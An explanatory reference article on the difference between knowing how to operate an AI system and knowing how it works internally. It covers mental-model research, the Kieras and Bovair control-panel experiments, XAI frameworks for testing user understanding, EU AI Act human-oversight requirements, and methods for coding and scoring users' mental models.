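# Knowing how to operate an AI system and knowing how it works internally

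## What it means to operate a system and to know how it works

A person can use a machine well without knowing what happens inside it. Researchers who study how people understand artificial intelligence (AI) systems therefore distinguish operational understanding from structural understanding. Operational understanding is knowing how to use, steer and correct a system. Structural understanding is knowing which inputs, parts and steps produce the system's outputs, and why. A user may have plenty of one and little of the other, so a good score on a test of one is not by itself evidence of the other.

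A home thermostat shows the difference between operating a system and knowing how it works. To warm a cold room to 20 degrees faster, some people set the dial well above 20. In the university lecture notes *User Modelling*, Sas traces this mistake to experience with other heaters, on which more gas does mean more heat. A central-heating thermostat keeps the heating on until the room reaches the chosen temperature and then switches it off, so a higher setting does not warm the room any sooner. Someone who knows this can work out that 20 is the right setting, but someone who knows only the rule "set it to the temperature you want" will choose 20 too, so an observer could not tell from their use of the dial which of them understood the thermostat.

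An AI example is AuPair, an experimental internet radio service that Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built for *Tell Me More?* (2012) to study how much listeners need to know about a music recommender. The listener names an artist, and AuPair plays songs by similar artists. The listener can then rate songs, or tell the station to prefer or avoid certain descriptions, such as "garage rock". Operational understanding of AuPair means knowing these controls and what each does to the playlist. Structural understanding includes knowing how AuPair finds similar artists. It compares the words people use about them, drawn from music charts and internet sources, and gives a word more weight if it appears often for one artist and rarely for others. A listener who knows this can infer that a rare word like "Merseybeat" will steer the station better than a broad one like "oldies". A listener could also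 discover this by trying both words, without learning the reason.

### Mental models and explanations

Psychologists call a person's internal picture of a system a mental model. People use it to explain the system, predict its behavior and decide what to do with it. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who thinks that a computer displays whatever she types and remembers it once she presses "save". Her mental model leaves out nearly everything about computers, but it lets her predict correctly that she will lose her work if she turns the machine off before saving.

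Researchers can't inspect a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say, predict and do. Long practice with a device is a poor guide to a person's mental model of it. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 National Research Council review, describes a study in which Mayer and Bayman asked students to predict what a calculator would do after various key presses. All the students had used calculators before, yet they disagreed about when the machine works out a result. Some thought it did so as soon as a number was entered, some when the user pressed plus, and some only when the user pressed equals. The review also questioned the evidence that people form mental models at all, and its doubts still apply to much of the field. Most of that evidence came from people's own reports, which may be rationalizations after the fact, and from improvements in their performance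 after someone had taught them a model.

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making AI systems understandable to the people who use them, oversee them or are affected by their decisions. Much of this research consists of devising explanations and testing whether they help. In this literature, an explanation is information about how a system works or why it gave a particular output, presented to a person in words, pictures or numbers.

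The quality of an explanation needs to be measured separately from the quality of the reader's mental model, because a reader can misunderstand even an accurate and complete explanation. Kulesza and colleagues grade explanations on soundness and completeness, terms borrowed from formal logic. Soundness is how accurately each part of the explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. Suppose a song recommender combines a hundred decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions about a song. An explanation that replaces them with one simplified tree is less sound. If the recommender also uses the listening habits of fifteen similar people and the explanation shows only five of them, it is less complete.

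### Functional and structural mental models

The definitions most relevant to XAI come from the same two papers. In 2012 Kulesza and colleagues divided mental models into functional (or shallow) and structural (or deep) ones. A person with a functional model of a computer knows how to use it but not how it works in detail, while a person with a structural model understands in detail how and why it works. The 2013 paper repeats the distinction almost word for word. A functional model in this sense is operational understanding, and a structural model is structural understanding.

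"Functional" has another meaning in XAI. In a functional evaluation, often called "functionally grounded", researchers score an explanation by computation, without human participants. Suppose a developer explains a complicated model with a short list of rules. The developer can run the model and the rules on the same 1,000 inputs and count how often they agree. If they agree on 930, the score is 93%. The developer can also count the rules as a rough indication of how easy the list is to read. Neither number measures what a person learned from the rules, since no person read them. A strong functional evaluation is therefore not evidence that users acquired a functional mental model, or any other kind.

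Kulesza and colleagues also claimed that structural models matter most when something goes wrong. They reasoned that a structural model is more complete than a functional one, and that a person who has only learned how to use a thing may lack the concepts needed to deal with behavior they weren't prepared for. They pointed out that knowing how to use a computer does not mean you can fix one that fails to power on. In 2013 Kulesza and colleagues added that the psychologist Donald Norman had reported many cases in which a wrong mental model led people to act in ways that had unexpected consequences.

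This is plausible, but Norman's cases show only that false beliefs about a system cause mistakes. Detailed true beliefs may not be the cure, since a person with a reliable procedure and no beliefs about the inside might avoid the same mistakes. The claim also becomes true by definition if a researcher counts every successful repair as proof of structural understanding. To test it, researchers must measure or control what people know about the inside separately from what they manage to do. Psychologists had done this with a simple device almost thirty years earlier.

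### Where the distinction came from

Kulesza and colleagues cite *Mental Models*, a 1983 book by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, for the general idea of a mental model and for the point about missing concepts. The book was about language and inference, not machines. Work on machines developed around the same time, as computers reached offices and people with no technical training had to learn to use them. Norman watched calculator users press the "clear" key several times when once would do. In *Cognitive Engineering* he discussed a novice sailor who steers by reading the compass, working out which way the boat must turn, and only then moving the tiller. Steering this way is very hard, but experienced sailors object that the task is not complex at all with the right conceptual model.

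By the mid-1980s, researchers were using the words "functional" and "structural" to describe users' models. diSessa (1985), in *A Principled Design for an Integrated Computational Environment*, applied them to the design of a programming system for beginners. His example of a functional model, taken from the researcher Richard Young, is again the pocket calculator. The user types a problem as she would write it on paper, and "=" means "give me the answer". The model is easy to learn because it fits arithmetic she already knows. It doesn't help her understand an entry such as 1 + +, which has no equivalent on paper but sets up a repeated calculation on some calculators. She also can't use it to work out what state the machine is in after 1 +, which she needs to know if she pressed plus but meant minus.

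diSessa did not conclude that everyone should learn the structure. A structural account is good for tracing an unexpected result step by step, but it is slow to use and hard to learn, and it is a poor guide to planning. A programmer who wants to pass information from one part of a program to another thinks of using a variable because she knows that variables serve that purpose. How the computer stores the variable does not enter into it. On this view structural understanding is no higher grade of operational understanding that brings the lower grade along with it. Each contains things that the other lacks.

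The meaning of "mental model" has shifted since the older literature. The 1987 review defines it as knowledge of what a system contains and how and why it works, which a person can "run" in the head to try out an action before taking it. The review classes memorized steps and methods as other kinds of knowledge. In studies from the 1980s that compare people "with a mental model" to people without one, the first group usually has some structural understanding, while the second has learned only what to do.

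### The control-panel experiments

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) begins with two strong and opposite intuitions, that knowing how a device works must be very valuable to its user and that it is hardly any use. The telephone supports the second, since almost everyone can place a call but very few people know how the network carries it. Kieras and Bovair proposed that knowing how a device works internally helps only if the user can infer from it what to do. They published the work under the same title in the journal *Cognitive Science* (Kieras and Bovair, 1984).

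Their device was a small panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The task was to make one of the lights flash. Twenty of the forty participants first learned a model of the device from a story and a block diagram. They read that the panel controlled the "phasers" (energy weapons) of the starship in *Star Trek*. Power ran from the ship through a booster to a main and a secondary accumulator, which stored it, and the selector set which accumulator fed the phasers. These participants had to answer every question on a quiz about the model before they could go on. The other twenty learned nothing about how the device worked internally.

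Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, and had to perform each one correctly three times in a row. Kieras and Bovair tested them immediately afterwards, then again after inviting them to find shortcuts, and once more about a week later.

| Measure | Learned the model first | Learned procedures only |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
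| Correct responses over the three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Short cuts used where one existed, a week later | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The people who knew the model did better on every measure, but their training took over six minutes longer in all. Learning the model took them 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds of training on the procedures. The extra time is not worthwhile for someone who will operate the panel only once. With repeated use, the model's benefits are better recall, faster work and the ability to see that a step is unnecessary.

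The gains were also uneven. On one procedure, in which the secondary accumulator has failed and the user must switch to the main one, the model cut training time from 380 seconds to 137, but on seven of the ten procedures the groups did not differ reliably in training time. Both groups did badly on one malfunction. A week later, 11% of the model group's responses to it and 21% of the other group's were correct. The main accumulator's light is on, so the accumulator works, the fault must be in the phasers, and trying the other accumulator is pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway, even though the model gave the model group the information needed to work this out. A characteristic error of the model group was to decide, without ever pressing the firing button, that the device could not work. This made up 28% of its errors, against 5% of the other group's.

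In a second experiment, with ten people, Kieras and Bovair taught no procedures. Participants had to discover how to make the light flash, and then how to cope with malfunctions, while thinking aloud. The five who knew the model needed an average of 7.4 actions to find their first working procedure, which took at least 7. Four of the other five first found a shorter procedure, which takes only 5 actions, but needed 26 to find it. They worked from left to right or tried every combination, and some began to suspect that the device was random or that the experimenters were tricking them.

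The gap between the groups closed with practice. On the first round of malfunctions, the group without the model averaged 23.1 actions per situation, while the group with the model averaged 9.2. By its third round, the group without the model averaged 8.2, about the same as the model group's 8.4 on its second, although three of its five members were still unsteady when their time ran out. People without structural understanding reached much the same operating skill after more practice, and a researcher who had tested only final performance would have found hardly any difference between the groups.

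### When knowing the inside helps

A follow-up experiment separated the kinds of information that the starship story had mixed. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, gave 30 people different accounts of the same panel and asked them to work out the procedures. Some read which control was on which power path, with or without the *Star Trek* setting. Others read about the imaginary physics of phasers, with nothing on the controls, or read nothing about how the panel worked inside. People who were told where the controls were needed 6.3 actions on average, and the *Star Trek* setting made no difference to them. People who were not told needed 21.0. Within this second group, those who read the physics averaged 17.7 actions and those who read nothing averaged 24.3. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only five people in each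 condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It does show that a long, vivid account of how a device works can be nearly useless for operating it, while a plain statement of how its parts are connected helps a great deal.

Kieras and Bovair drew the boundary accordingly. A device model should help people who are learning an unfamiliar device, finding a fault, working around a malfunction, pursuing a new goal or looking for a more efficient method. It should also help after a long break, when the user has forgotten the steps and must reconstruct them. It should do little for a device that is very simple or a procedure that the user knows by heart, which is why the telephone needs no model. The 1987 review reports a result from Halasz and Moran that fits. They taught students to use a calculator, some through step-by-step instructions and others with an account of its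 internal registers and stacks. The two groups did equally well on standard problems, and those who had learned about the inside did better on novel ones. (The same review states that Kieras and Bovair found no benefit from a model. Their own figures show the opposite.)

The claim that structural understanding matters most when something goes wrong is roughly right but, given these results, too broad. Eight of the ten control-panel procedures dealt with malfunctions, and the model made a large difference to some of them and none to others. The difference depended on whether users could work out the next action from the model and actually did so.

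That condition is harder to meet with an AI system. The panel had a handful of parts, each control acted on one of them, and the whole panel took about twenty minutes to study. Kieras and Bovair warned that users may learn a device model wrongly and then perform worse, and that a model of a very complex system may be too complex to be worth learning. A recommender that weighs thousands of words, or adjusts itself to each listener, has no block diagram that shows a user which setting to change. Someone has to choose which part of its workings to teach, and the follow-up experiment suggests the part that connects the user's controls to the system's outputs.

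## Deciding which kind of understanding to test

Before writing any questions, a researcher should specify what the user needs to be able to do with the system, then look for a test of that ability. A rejected job applicant and the developer of the hiring software may both need to understand it, but no single test would suit both.

Studies often measure understanding without first deciding which kind to test. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists measures of understanding used in medical studies. Some studies asked people whether a color bar was easy to interpret. Others asked them to name the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis, or compared the importance people gave to each input with its importance in the model. Someone could do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest, so readers learn little from a report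 of "better understanding" that doesn't say how it was measured. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), whether a person's understanding is adequate depends on the person, the object and the purpose.

### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of understanding that an explanation can produce. Comprehension is "knowing that", or knowledge a person can put into words. Enabledness is "knowing how" to do or decide something. Both can be shallow or deep. Deep comprehension connects many concepts, and deep enabledness lets a person act flexibly in new situations. No fixed line separates shallow from deep, because the depth a person needs varies with the subject and the goal.

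Their main example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". The program sets a counter to 99. A while-loop, which repeats lines of code as long as a condition holds, then prints a verse and subtracts 1 from the counter until it reaches zero.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Knows that the program prints the song, and that the lines inside the loop run as long as the counter is above zero | Knows that the loop changes the number its own condition checks, notices that the program will print "1 bottles", and sees that a similar loop could retry a download until it is complete |
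| Enabledness | Can make the song start at 77 or count down in twos | Can fix "1 bottles" by rearranging lines and combining several loops |

A person falls into one of four fields, depending on how deep their comprehension and enabledness are. A beginner is shallow on both. A self-taught programmer with no training in logic may write correct loop conditions from experience, and so have deep enabledness but shallow comprehension. Someone who has read a great deal about spinning wool by hand but has never learned how fast to draw out the fiber has deep comprehension but shallow enabledness. An expert is deep on both, which Buschmeier and colleagues regard as the basis of agency, the ability to control and adapt one's environment.

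They think the two types are connected. Learning more about loops helps a person write them, and a person also learns about loops by changing the code and watching the result. They argue that deep enabledness requires some comprehension, because even choosing the right tool or asking a chatbot a useful question takes some grasp of the problem. They also point out that a person can show comprehension only by doing something, such as summarizing a text, so every test of comprehension partly tests an ability.

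One of Buschmeier and colleagues' own examples fits this claim badly. Native English speakers choose correctly between "I work" and "I am working", but many could not explain the choice. Buschmeier and colleagues treat such cases as rare and suggest that knowledge becomes harder to verbalize as a skill becomes automatic. Yet native speakers mostly acquire their grammar without ever learning the rules in words. In the control-panel experiments, too, people who practiced reached much the same skill as people who were given a model of the device. The dependence is better regarded as a tendency, so a researcher who wants to know about both types of understanding has to test both. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest pairing a task with a questionnaire. If a person completes the task but can't say how or why, their comprehension is probably shallow, though it may still be developing. The researcher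 can test how deep the enabledness goes by changing the task and seeing whether the person still succeeds.

### Six abilities

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining understanding in XAI by what a person can do. It gives four reasons. Philosophers, psychologists, educators and AI researchers already describe understanding through abilities, so they could agree on such a definition. Abilities are varied enough to match the needs of different users. Researchers can test abilities more easily than a person's internal states. Finally, abilities show how understanding is supposed to serve a further goal such as fairness. For example, an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to be able to judge a decision, while a developer who has to correct an unfair system needs to be able to change it.

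Their running example is an AI system that ranks job applicants from résumés and the results of cognitive tests. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. One applicant, April, comes 10th. Speith and colleagues sort the relevant abilities into six clusters, roughly from the least to the most demanding:

- Recognizing is grasping what a piece of information stands for, for example that the number next to April's name is her rank.
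- Assessing is judging whether an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate or likely to be.
- Predicting is anticipating what the system will do with a given input.
- Intervening is acting on the system to reach a goal, by changing either its input or its workings.
- Explaining is giving the causes of an output, or describing how the system's parts work together.
- Designing is specifying the parts of a system and their organization so that the whole meets certain requirements.

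A person predicts by reasoning from an input to its likely output, and can learn to do so just by watching the system. To intervene, they must reason backwards from the outcome they want to the change that would produce it. Explaining is at the same level of the hierarchy as intervening, but a person may be able to change a system without being able to put that knowledge into words, or explain it without having the technical skill to change it. Designing is at the top. Training a deep neural network does not count as designing it, because the developer never specifies how the finished network works. Speith and colleagues knew of no study that had tested designing in an experiment.

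The order is only a tendency. Someone may be able to explain exactly how the system ranked April without knowing enough about the job to judge whether the rank is right. A higher ability is also not always a better aim. A hiring manager needs only to recognize the ranks to follow the system's recommendations, and a clear display can be enough for that, without any information about how the system works.

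### Abilities without understanding

A person can seem to have one of these abilities without understanding anything. They may repeat an explanation word for word or, if the system has only a few possible outputs, predict correctly by luck. Speith and colleagues reply that such a person hasn't really explained or predicted anything, so the test is at fault. They think a better test would ask people to rephrase the explanation or predict a range of altered cases. Someone who guesses at random between "invite" and "reject" will be right about one applicant half the time, but right about ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Speith and colleagues would also exclude people's ratings of their own understanding, because people can feel that they understand without having the ability.

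This deals with luck and parroting, but it does not show where a real ability comes from. A recruitment consultant who has seen hundreds of the system's rankings may predict new ones reliably without knowing anything about how it works. Speith and colleagues agree that predicting does not necessarily require causal knowledge. Good predictions can also come from intuition about the subject matter, so *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) supplements prediction accuracy with multiple-choice questions about the model's logic and a task in which people identify where the model is weak. The objection therefore applies only when a researcher concludes from a good test that people know how the system works, and not when the conclusion is just that they can predict it.

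Speith and colleagues also consider the reverse problem, that a person may understand a system but be unable to show it. Explaining takes language skills, for example, so a low score on a written explanation may reflect poor writing. They adapt this point from the philosopher Krishnan, who argued that abilities more plausibly result from a system's interpretability than constitute it. They grant that tests of abilities may be only fallible evidence of understanding in a more demanding philosophical sense. But they want a useful definition, and in practice the ability is often what matters, since April is no better off if a hiring manager understands why the system rejected her but can't explain it to her.

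### What the knowledge is about

The distinction between operational and structural understanding only partly matches the one between enabledness and comprehension, because the first concerns what the knowledge is about (use or mechanism) and the second concerns the form it takes ("knowing how" or "knowing that"). A hiring manager can recite from the manual that she may override a ranking without ever having found the button. A technician can be good at repairing the inside of a system but unable to describe well what she does.

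Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, separated the form of understanding from its subject in an experiment with the board game Quarto!, in which each player chooses the piece that the opponent must place next. Trained student assistants explained the game to 104 people. Some explanations focused on the pieces and rules, some on strategy and goals, and some on how the rules make the strategies possible. Agree-or-disagree questions about both rules and strategy then measured participants' comprehension, and multiple-choice questions about pictured game situations measured their enabledness. Participants who were told how the rules make the strategies possible scored higher on enabledness than the other two groups combined, by a little under half a standard deviation, but their comprehension scores were not reliably different.

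The result is fragile. The enabledness scale had only six questions and an internal consistency of 0.49, where 1 means that the questions measured the same thing perfectly. The effect also stops being statistically significant if the analysis includes two participants who failed an attention check. The questions about rules and strategy did not form separate scales, so the experiment does not establish that knowledge of the two subjects can be measured separately. It does show how to design a study that keeps form and subject apart.

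The table below combines the two divisions and applies them to the hiring system. It is this reference's own.

| | Knowing that | Knowing how |
|---|---|---|
| About use | Can state that the ranking is only advice and that the manager may invite someone further down | Can override a rank or correct a file with a wrong entry |
| About mechanism | Can state which inputs determine a rank and how the system combines them | Can find and repair the step that misreads employment dates |

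Operational understanding belongs in the top right cell and structural understanding in the bottom left. Studies are most likely to mislabel what falls into the other two cells. A quiz on the manual tests facts about use, and a person with full marks may still be unable to operate the system. A person who repairs the system successfully may be following a memorized routine without understanding how the system works.

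### Testing each ability in the hiring example

Test questions can have definite answers only if the hiring system's workings are specified. Speith and colleagues suggest a decision tree as one possibility. Suppose the tree puts everyone who scored below 70 on the cognitive test into the bottom group. Applicants who scored 70 or more go into the top group if they have at least three years of work experience, and into the middle group if they have less. Within each group, the system ranks applicants by test score, highest first. April scored 82 and has been employed for three years, but the system excludes her year of parental leave. It therefore counts two years of experience, puts her in the middle group and ranks her 10th overall.

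| Ability | Who needs it | Test question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Hiring manager | What does the "10" next to April's name mean? | Nine applicants rank above her |
| Assessing | Applicant | Here are your file and the factors behind your rank. Is anything open to challenge? | The missing year of parental leave |
| Predicting | Applicant | Which group would April be in with a test score of 65? | The bottom group |
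| Intervening on the input | Applicant | What would put April in the top group next time? | One more year of counted experience (a higher test score would not do it) |
| Intervening on the workings | Developer | Change the system so that parental leave counts as experience | April moves to the top group, and applicants who took no leave stay in theirs |
| Explaining | Hiring manager | Tell April in your own words why she is not in the top group | Her score is high enough, but the system counted two years of experience and requires three |
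| Designing | Developer | Specify a new ranking system that meets given limits on accuracy and fairness | A full description of inputs, parts and steps that meets the limits |

Other people would need different versions of these questions. Speith and colleagues imagine an external auditor, Sam, who checks whether the system is fair overall. He has to assess statistics on many applicants instead of one decision, and predict whether the system will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness.

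The two rows on intervening belong to different parts of the two-by-two table. April might answer her question correctly because the company told her that three years of experience would have put her in the top group. She can act on this without knowing anything else about the tree. The developer has to find the step that counts experience before she can make her change. A study reporting that its participants "could intervene" should therefore specify what they changed. Predicting is ambiguous in another way, because April could get the answer from the tree's rules or from seeing what happened to other applicants with low scores.

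The same group of people can do well or badly depending on which ability is tested. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard that showed how fairly an algorithm suggested vacancies to different groups. On a task of assessing, most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. But on a test of how the dashboard and its fairness measures worked, their median score was 43.2% after using it, only slightly above the 39.6% from before. An employer who needs staff to notice a disadvantaged group might be satisfied with these results, but one who wants them to choose between fairness measures should not be. The test also combined factual questions, predictions and free explanations, with explanations carrying 48% of the points, so the total score alone does not show which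 of these people found hard.

### What Article 14 requires of human overseers

For some systems, the law specifies part of what users must be able to do. The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, according to National Law Review. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect this classification, so a high-risk hiring system would remain high-risk even if a hiring manager made the final decision.

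Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including employment. It set the date at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product legislation in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

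The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not use Speith and colleagues' terms, so matching its requirements to their six abilities takes some judgment. Interpreting the output correctly corresponds to recognizing. Understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitoring it for anomalies and unexpected performance, requires assessing. It also requires some predicting, since people can't notice unexpected behavior unless they expected something else. Deciding to disregard or override an output is assessing followed by action. Stopping the system safely is intervening, though it may need only a stop button.

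The remaining demand is that overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. None of the six abilities covers this awareness, which concerns the overseer more than the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also lists it separately from understanding the system's capacities and limitations.

Article 14 doesn't expressly require overseers to explain or design the system. An overseer can know that a hiring system underrates people with career breaks without knowing which step causes this. The article therefore mostly requires operational understanding, along with some facts about what the system does well and badly. Detecting anomalies may also require knowing how the system works internally. Internal knowledge helped Kieras and Bovair's participants with some malfunctions but not others,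 and the law's wording isn't enough to determine which case a hiring system resembles.

The article also sets no standard for how much understanding is enough. Speith and colleagues criticized the demand for "sufficient understanding" in the draft Act because the understanding people need varies with who they are and what they need it for, and the phrase "properly understand" in the current text has the same weakness. An employer who wants to check whether a hiring manager is ready therefore has to set the standard. One suitable test would mix files the system has misread with files it has read correctly, and record whether the manager finds the misread ones, overrides their ranks and leaves the others alone.

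## Testing what people know about a system's workings

A hiring manager who catches every file a ranking system misreads can oversee the system, but she may have no idea how it ranks people. To find out whether she knows, a researcher has to compare her beliefs about how it works with how it actually works. That requires an answer key, a way to elicit her beliefs, and a rule for scoring them.

### Writing the answer key

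For a simple system, the key can be a list of short statements that together describe how it works. The hiring system from the previous section needs six:

1. It uses the applicant's score on the cognitive test.
2. It uses the applicant's years of work experience.
3. It leaves parental leave out of those years.
4. It puts everyone who scored below 70 in the bottom group, whatever their experience.
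5. It puts applicants who scored 70 or more in the top group if they have at least three years of experience, and in the middle group if they have less.
6. It ranks applicants within each group by test score.

Statements 1 to 3 describe inputs, and statements 4 to 6 describe the process. The two groups are worth scoring separately, because people often know which inputs a system uses without knowing how it combines them. The key should also list likely mistakes, such as the belief that the system adds the test score to the years of experience. Some answers will be vague, so the researcher needs a rule, written in advance, for whether a manager gets credit for saying that the system "weighs up" the score and the experience.

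Researchers can also build the key from an expert's explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) does this for a car's cruise control. It breaks a three-sentence explanation into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, one of which is that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. Researchers then look for the same elements in a user's explanation. But a user gets no credit for knowing something true that the expert left out.

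### Drawing out the mental model

Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, group the methods for eliciting mental models into four families. Researchers can ask people questions in interviews or in writing. They can have participants think aloud during a task or teach the system back to someone else. They can set structured questions, such as comprehension scales and prediction tests, or they can have people draw the system or sort cards. Sanchez and colleagues note that the methods assume different things about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare.

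Each method also has practical drawbacks, many of which Hoffman and colleagues list. Thinking aloud produces rich material, but the material takes a long time to transcribe and analyze, and speaking can change how people do the task. Interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. A drawing can show how a person thinks the parts are connected, whereas card sorting mostly shows which concepts the person considers similar. People understand a system better after explaining it in their own words, so they learn from a test that asks for an explanation. A quicker method is to give people an explanation with deliberate errors and ask them to find the errors.

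Written questions let researchers reach more people. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, asked 66 people open questions online, as a substitute for thinking aloud, before and after they used a chatbot for business-travel rules. They also had people agree or disagree with statements, because it is hard to measure a mental model without influencing it. The open questions were about what a chatbot can understand and what kind of answers it gives, so the replies mostly show what people expect when using one, rather than what they believe about how it works internally.

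Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because people who do well on one may do badly on another. They cite an experiment by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior any better. To save effort, they suggest giving the full set of tasks to only 10 to 12 participants. If the quality of these participants' mental models correlates with their performance with the system, later studies could measure performance alone. A correlation from so few people is a weak basis for dropping the test of understanding, because with 12 people it has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and it may not hold for another task.

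### Coding and scoring the answers

Suppose two hiring managers explain the ranking system in their own words. Ana says that it adds the test score and the years of experience, that a good university helps, and that anyone under 70 on the test goes to the bottom. Ben says only that it uses the test score.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 3 (statements 1, 2 and 4 of the key) | 1 (statement 1) |
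| Incorrect statements | 2 (adding up, universities) | 0 |
| Correct minus incorrect | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the key covered | 3 of 6, or 50% | 1 of 6, or 17% |
| Share of own statements that are true | 3 of 5, or 60% | 1 of 1, or 100% |

Subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones gives Ana and Ben the same score, although Ana knows more and also has more false beliefs. The last two rows show this difference by applying completeness and soundness to a person's mental model instead of an explanation. A study that publishes only the subtracted score hides the difference and may also give higher scores to people who talk more.

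Coders have to decide which words match which statement, and they can disagree, so two people usually code the same answers independently. The Jaccard index measures their agreement by dividing the number of codes that both applied by the number that at least one of them applied. If both coders give Ana statements 1, 2 and 4, but one records only the mistake about adding and the other only the mistake about universities, they share three of five codes, an agreement of 60%. Another common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that coders would reach by chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. A Jaccard index of 83% and a kappa of 0.73 are therefore not on the same scale.

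### A test on a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues used free explanation and coding in their 2013 experiment on soundness and completeness. Each participant gave the music recommender the names of five artists. The recommender searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm for the 15 whose listening overlapped most with that list, and took 20 more artists from those the 15 users played. A set of 100 decision trees then chose songs by these artists, using features such as tempo, loudness and key.

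The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs. They had explanations on paper that differed between four groups, but everyone got a full list of the song features the recommender could use.

| Group | People | Explanation of why it chose a song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
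| Medium soundness, medium completeness | 5 | One tree that approximates the 100 | 10 | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | 4 | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | 4 | A rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it, and participants answered written questions at the end. The researchers counted three things as correct: naming a song feature that the system uses, describing how it finds artists through similar listeners, and saying that it chooses songs by a combination of features. They counted two as incorrect: naming a feature that the system does not use, and misdescribing the process, for example as a single path through one decision tree. They used four other codes to record gaps, such as uncertainty or a wish for more detail, which did not affect the score.

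Two researchers independently coded two complete transcripts, 12% of the data, and reached a Jaccard index of 83%. One of them then coded the rest. Each participant's score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. What people said during the session and what they wrote afterwards counted equally.

The best score was 8.4. The group with the most sound and most complete explanations took three of the top four places. Most people given the medium explanations scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected that compromise between detail and simplicity to work best. People whose explanations were sound but incomplete had some of the worst mental models.

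Participants learned features better than process. They seldom talked about process, and in the final questionnaire only members of the high-soundness, high-completeness group correctly described how the recommender chose songs. Every participant also made mistakes about features, at some point thinking the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One woman had read the list of features several times and still asked whether the computer used lyrics. Participants in the two groups with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 valid features and 4.6 invalid ones, compared with 4.3 valid and 6.3 invalid in the other two groups.

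Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the detailed trees absorbed people's attention. They report that participants with highly sound explanations looked at the overview of the process about half as often as participants with the simplest ones. But the group with sound, incomplete explanations never received the overview, so this comparison cannot explain its poor scores. Those participants may have scored poorly simply because nobody had told them how the whole process worked.

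Participants in the medium group could also lose points for repeating what their sheet said, because it described one decision tree and the real recommender used 100. Scoring answers against the real recommender is the right way to test knowledge of it, but some low scores may come from people who learned an inaccurate explanation well.

A study of seventeen people can show very little about which explanations work best. Kulesza and colleagues call the study qualitative, and most groups had only four people. Even if the explanations had made no difference, one group or another would take at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. The study also made explanations more complete by adding the overview, more listeners and the recommender's certainty about each song all at once, so it can't separate their effects. Certainty probably contributed little, since only two people mentioned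 it. The finding about features and process is better supported because it appeared across the groups, but it too comes from one recommender and a session of less than two hours.

### How wrong models persist

More time with a system does not necessarily correct a wrong idea of how it works. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed eight office workers for six weeks. Displays outside their managers' doors went from red to green to show whether the manager was free to talk. The system, trained on the managers' hourly reports, estimated their availability from typing and mouse use, open windows on the computer, nearby wireless networks and sound. For half of the workers, the display also listed up to three inputs that had most influenced the current estimate.

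Tullio and colleagues interviewed each worker once before the displays went up and four times afterwards. They asked which sensors the system used, how important each one was and how the system combined them. They then had the worker apply this account to recent experiences with the display. Two workers described a series of yes-or-no rules. Two thought the system recognized activities and ranked them by importance. Three, who came closest to the truth, believed it compared current activity with past averages.

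The eighth worker believed throughout the study that the manager set the color by hand. When the display was red but the manager was free, this worker supposed that the manager had finished her work and hadn't yet pressed the key. The worker was in the group that saw the most influential inputs, but took them to be the manager's justification for her choice.

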